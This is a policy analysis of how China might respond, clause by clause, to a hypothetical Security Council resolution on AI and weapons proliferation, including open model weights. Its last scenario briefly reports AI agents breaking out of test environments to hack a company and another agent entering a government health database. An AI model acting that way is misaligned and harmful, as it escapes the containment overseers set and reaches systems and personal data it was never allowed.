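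The strongest Chinese statement in favour of a Council role came in September 2025, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the Council was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). A sponsor could quote this to any Chinese diplomat who objected that AI was outside the Council's remit. However, "assist" is a weak term that could mean only holding more meetings.

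Fu Cong has been warier of the Council making rules. In December 2024 he told it that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and that China opposed their imposing rules on the rest, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). An opponent of an AI resolution could cite that remark, since the Council has only 15 members.

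On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced AI models. Fu called on governments to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to fight resolutely against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products, encouraged open-source release and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology. At the Council two months later, he asked governments not to overstretch the concept of national security or put up technological barriers. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) doesn't mention terrorists in its account of the November speech, but a short news report may not include everything he said.

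In these speeches, as published or reported, no Chinese official asked for a binding AI resolution or ruled one out.

### Who has proposed a resolution

Some scholars have suggested widening resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's effect on the spread of WMD, but no government appears to have put such a draft before the Council. France came closest at the September meeting, which its foreign minister chaired, by making the legal argument a sponsor would need. It argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because the technology makes dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking more accessible, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

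At the same meeting Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted ways for states to assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments. It would be fairly easy to write the ban into a resolution, but far harder to persuade Beijing to accept verification.

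The other permanent members gave a potential sponsor of the resolution little encouragement. The American representative warned against moving toward global governance. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Even non-binding language is hard to agree on. The presidential statement of 11 September 2026, the Council's first on terrorism in five years, followed reportedly tense talks over new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

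### A hypothetical draft

The following text is hypothetical and borrows its order and some of its language from resolution 1540. "Weights" are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

*The Security Council, using its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter,*

1. *Decides* that no State may give any form of support to non-State actors seeking to use AI to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
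2. *Decides* that all States shall make it a crime for non-State actors to use AI for these purposes, or to attempt, assist or finance such use;
3. *Decides* that all States shall require developers to test their most capable models, before release, for the ability to help make such weapons;
4. *Decides* that all States shall require developers to limit access to any dangerous functions they find to users whose identity and purpose they have checked;
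5. *Decides* that all States shall prevent the open release, and control the transfer abroad, of the weights of models above a set level of capability;
6. *Establishes* a Committee of all Council members, and *calls upon* States to report to it within six months on the steps they have taken;
7. *Authorises* the Committee's experts to inspect developers, and *calls upon* States to deny computing services to developers that break these rules;
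8. *Invites* States to provide training, equipment and computing power to States that request help, and *affirms* that these measures shall not hamper the peaceful use of AI.

Governments vote on a resolution as a whole, so "block" in the table means China would probably stop the entire resolution if the sponsors refused to change that clause. High confidence means a different answer would be surprising, and low confidence means the estimate is only a little better than a guess.

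| Clause | Likely response | Wording that would change the answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No help to non-state actors | Back | Shape, if "support" could include publishing a general-purpose model | High |
| 2. Criminal laws | Back | Shape, if developers could be guilty without knowing of the crime | High |
| 3. Testing | Shape | Back, with national standards; block, with compulsory foreign testers | Medium |
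| 4. Restricted access | Shape | Back, if nationality is irrelevant; block, with a list of trusted countries | Low |
| 5. Model weights | Block | Shape, if states only had to stop models that fail a national assessment | Medium |
| 6. Reports | Back | Shape, if states had to disclose detailed test results | Medium |
| 7. Inspection and enforcement | Block | Back, if experts visited only by invitation and the call to deny services went | High |
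| 8. Assistance and peaceful use | Back | Shape, if the sponsors removed the guarantee | High |

### Help and criminal use

China accepted the substance of clauses 1 and 2 when it voted for resolution 1540, and Fu's call in September 2026 to fight terrorists' misuse of AI is consistent with them. The clauses would place little burden on China, because its criminal law presumably covers such misuse already.

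For the same reason, the two clauses might add little to existing law. They would still settle any argument over whether help from an AI system counts, and give governments with old criminal codes a reason to update them. A resolution with only these clauses would be the easiest for China to support, but it would not restrict what developers could release.

"Any form of support" comes from resolution 1540, where it mostly brings to mind money, materials and shelter. Applied to AI, the phrase could cover much more. Suppose a state-funded institute in Beijing publishes a general-purpose model, and a terrorist in another country downloads it. The institute has in a sense helped him without knowing he exists. China would want "knowingly" in both clauses. That would protect the institute, but it would also reward a government that deliberately avoided finding out. "Knows or has good reason to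 know" would be a fair compromise, and negotiators would then argue mostly about what counts as a good reason.

### Testing and restricted access

The 2023 Initiative and Zhang's speech that year both favour testing AI for risks, so China would struggle to oppose clause 3 in principle. It would ask who writes the test, who runs it and who sees the result. Chinese guidance on such testing is still voluntary, so a binding duty would go further than China has gone at home.

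Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council in September for common standards for measuring what advanced models can do, and Amodei wanted common standards for testing them, according to Xinhua. China would probably prefer each government to set its own standards. It would have at least one good reason, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains sensitive questions and answers. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give a UN committee a set of questions about nuclear weapon design.

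Under national testing, a government could pass its own companies' models too easily. States could reduce this problem by publishing their methods and overall findings while keeping the questions secret. China might accept that, particularly if the resolution let countries without laboratories rely on another country's tests, since some of them would probably choose China's.

China's response to clause 4, on restricted access, is harder to predict. Chinese law already makes many online services check their users' real identities, so the technical burden on Chinese companies that run their own chatbots would be modest. But American companies could use the same clause to shut out Chinese users. A virologist at a vaccine institute in Wuhan might have an excellent reason to use a restricted biology tool, and an American developer might refuse her because of where she works. China would call that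 discrimination, while the developer would say it could not verify what she told it.

China would therefore want developers to judge the user's purpose and ignore nationality. American negotiators would resist any wording that seemed to give Chinese laboratories a right to American tools. The resolution could avoid this dispute by specifying only whom developers must refuse to serve. China might accept this to secure an agreement, or it might decide that the Council was endorsing American restrictions. Confidence here is low because China's past votes offer no close parallel.

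### Reports, inspections and assistance

Clause 6 copies the milder verb of resolution 1540, which "calls upon" states to report. According to the United Nations, 185 of its 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee a first report by August 2025, but eight still had not after 21 years. China sent its first report early. It would sit on the new committee, and if the committee worked by consensus, as the 1540 Committee does, China could block any decision.

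China would object if reports had to list which models had failed which tests. Competitors would learn about a company's weaknesses, and terrorists might learn which model to download. Russia is the greater danger to this clause. It resists digital subjects in the 1540 Committee, and in August 2025 its representative also rejected giving that committee powers of control and oversight. A separate committee would avoid the objection to digital subjects but not the one to control and oversight powers.

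China would be most certain to reject Clause 7. The closest precedent is its refusal to let the Council endorse interdiction in 2004, and its Hormuz veto of April 2026 also suggests this. One of China's stated reasons for the veto, according to CGTN, was that others could misinterpret or abuse the draft's language on armed escorts. Resolution 1540 has survived partly because it has no comparable clause. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that even the resolution's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that hasn't asked for them.

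The best counterevidence is that China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, under a treaty with detailed limits on what they may do. In September 2017 it also voted for a North Korea resolution that called on states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. The consent requirement made that resolution acceptable to China, and a similar one would probably make clause 7 acceptable too. Visits by invitation could help a government that wanted advice, but they would do nothing about one that was hiding something.

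China would be happy with clause 8. Its ambassador made a point of asking for help for developing countries when he explained his vote in 2004, according to the United Nations. The verb "invites" also suits China, which could choose whom to help and do so in its own name. The wording is less satisfactory for recipients. The 1540 Committee's chair reported in 2025 that 24 states had submitted 33 requests for assistance, and resolution 1540 obliges nobody to grant them.

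China might well ask for a stronger guarantee of peaceful use. In August 2025 its representative told the Council that governments must commit to lifting restrictions on developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes. The United States would probably veto the resolution if clause 8 included that commitment. If China insisted on it anyway, that would suggest it didn't much want the resolution.

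### Open release of model weights

Of the eight clauses, Clause 5 would provide the most protection and be among the hardest to negotiate. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards and can share copies, which the company can't recall.

China has strong reasons to defend open release. Free models attract users and developers abroad, and they are much of what China can offer poorer countries, which often can't train a leading model themselves. An American company can't cut those countries off from a model they've already downloaded.

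Some arguments for open release are unrelated to China. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, told the Council in September that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry" of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more use of open-source tools to spread capabilities and control. Defenders against cyberattacks also benefit from the same tools as attackers. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread.

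China would probably oppose a clause like this one:

> *Decides* that all States shall prohibit the open release of the weights of any AI model above the capability thresholds in relevant multilateral arrangements, and shall prohibit the transfer of such weights to any State that does not participate in those arrangements;

A group of governments that might not include China would set the thresholds. The group could later lower the thresholds, and every UN member would then have to enforce the new limits. A Chinese company could lose the right to publish a model that posed no particular weapons risk because the model was good at many things. The ban on transfers would also divide countries into members and outsiders, which is China's standard complaint about the supplier groups. Letting a committee of Council members set the thresholds by consensus would remove most of these objections, but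 any of the 15 members could then block any threshold.

China could probably accept this version:

> *Decides* that all States, in accordance with their national laws, shall require developers to assess, before releasing the weights of a highly capable AI model, whether the model, including after modification, would give non-State actors substantial help in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and shall prohibit the release of models found to give such help; and *affirms* that nothing in this paragraph restricts the release of other models or the transfer of AI technology for peaceful purposes;

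Developers could still publish models by default, and would have to withhold a model only because of the danger it posed, not its general ability or destination. The Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian has proposed much the same rule, so Chinese officials would have heard the idea from one of their own experts. They might still object, because the clause would turn voluntary guidance into a legal duty for one of China's most successful industries. They would probably want their government to decide what counts as "substantial", which the phrase "in accordance with their national laws" largely allows.

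The milder clause loses the most protection by letting each government decide. People can download a model from anywhere, so the most permissive country would set the real standard for everyone. In an example with invented numbers, ten countries each have one developer about to publish a dangerous model, and each government independently has a 90 percent chance of noticing. The chance that all ten notice is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Because one failure is enough to put a dangerous model on the internet, national tests that look fairly reliable individually could provide weak protection together.

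The milder clause covers only public release, so it would also miss private transfers. A developer whose model had failed the assessment could still sell a copy to a foreign company with poor security, and thieves could steal it from there. China might agree to a duty to protect the weights of such models against theft wherever they are kept, because Chinese companies want to protect their models anyway. It would be much less willing to require a license for each transfer.

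Neither version would do anything about models that are already public.

If the sponsors had to choose, keeping "including after modification" would matter more than securing an international threshold. Many models refuse dangerous requests when they are released, but users can often remove that behaviour with a little retraining. An assessment that ignores this will pass models that should fail. The phrase doesn't single out any country or reveal any secrets, so China would have little principled reason to refuse it, though its developers might complain about the cost.

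### Three scenarios

*The United States sponsors the draft.* This would remove the danger of an American veto, but it would also affect the draft's contents. An administration that rejects global regulation of AI would be unlikely to propose strong testing duties for American companies. It would be more interested in crimes, transfers abroad and enforcement, and would probably begin with something like clauses 1, 2, 5 and 7. China would see clauses 5 and 7 as an extension of the chip controls.

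China would then try to shape the text, much as it did in 2004, and would probably vote for it if the sponsors dropped enforcement and used the milder clause on weights. If they refused, China would probably block it. But China hasn't vetoed anything alone since 1999, so Russia's position would matter a lot. In 2004 Russia became a sponsor, which left China as the only permanent member that wasn't one. American diplomats would do well to seek Russia's sponsorship again, though it would be harder to get now because Russia thinks each state should decide its own AI controls.

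*Developing countries sponsor the draft.* If Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil wrote the text, China could hardly dismiss it as the work of a small group of Western countries. The sponsors would probably leave out clause 7 and soften clause 5 without China asking, since their own companies and universities use open models. China would probably support the resulting draft or seek only small changes.

The sponsors would probably also strengthen clause 8. If they added a demand to lift "undue" export restrictions, the United States would have a reason to veto the resolution, and China could vote yes without having to test a model. The best sign of China's sincerity would be whether it helped its partners find wording the United States could tolerate before the vote.

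Developing countries may not want the Council to handle this. Several objected to its lawmaking in 2004. According to the United Nations, Pakistan repeated a proposal in August 2025 for a UN working group, open to every state, that would ensure fair access to technology and examine cases where suppliers had refused it. China might well prefer a forum like that, where other states could not quickly outvote it on a binding rule.

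*The draft follows a serious incident.* The Council can move quickly after an attack. It adopted resolution 1373, which China supported, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But lesser incidents don't have that effect. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, and in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Those events were part of the background to France's Council meeting, which produced no resolution. Getting the Council to act would probably take deaths, or a very near miss with a chemical or biological weapon.

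China's response would then depend largely on whose model the attackers had used. If it was an American model that the developer ran on its own computers, China could demand strict testing and benefit from Washington's hesitation. If it was an open Chinese model, the United States would demand something like the strict version of clause 5, and China would have to choose between protecting its developers and looking indifferent to the victims. China might first question the evidence, as it did over Syria in 2017, especially since a downloaded model is hard to trace.

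In either case, China would probably back clauses 1, 2, 6 and 8 within days and accept a firmer testing duty than it would in calmer times. For weights, the most promising compromise would be a temporary rule, such as a one-year ban on releasing new models with the specific ability the attackers had used. The Council could extend the ban only if no permanent member voted against it. China could therefore end the ban after a year by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did in 2024 with the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.
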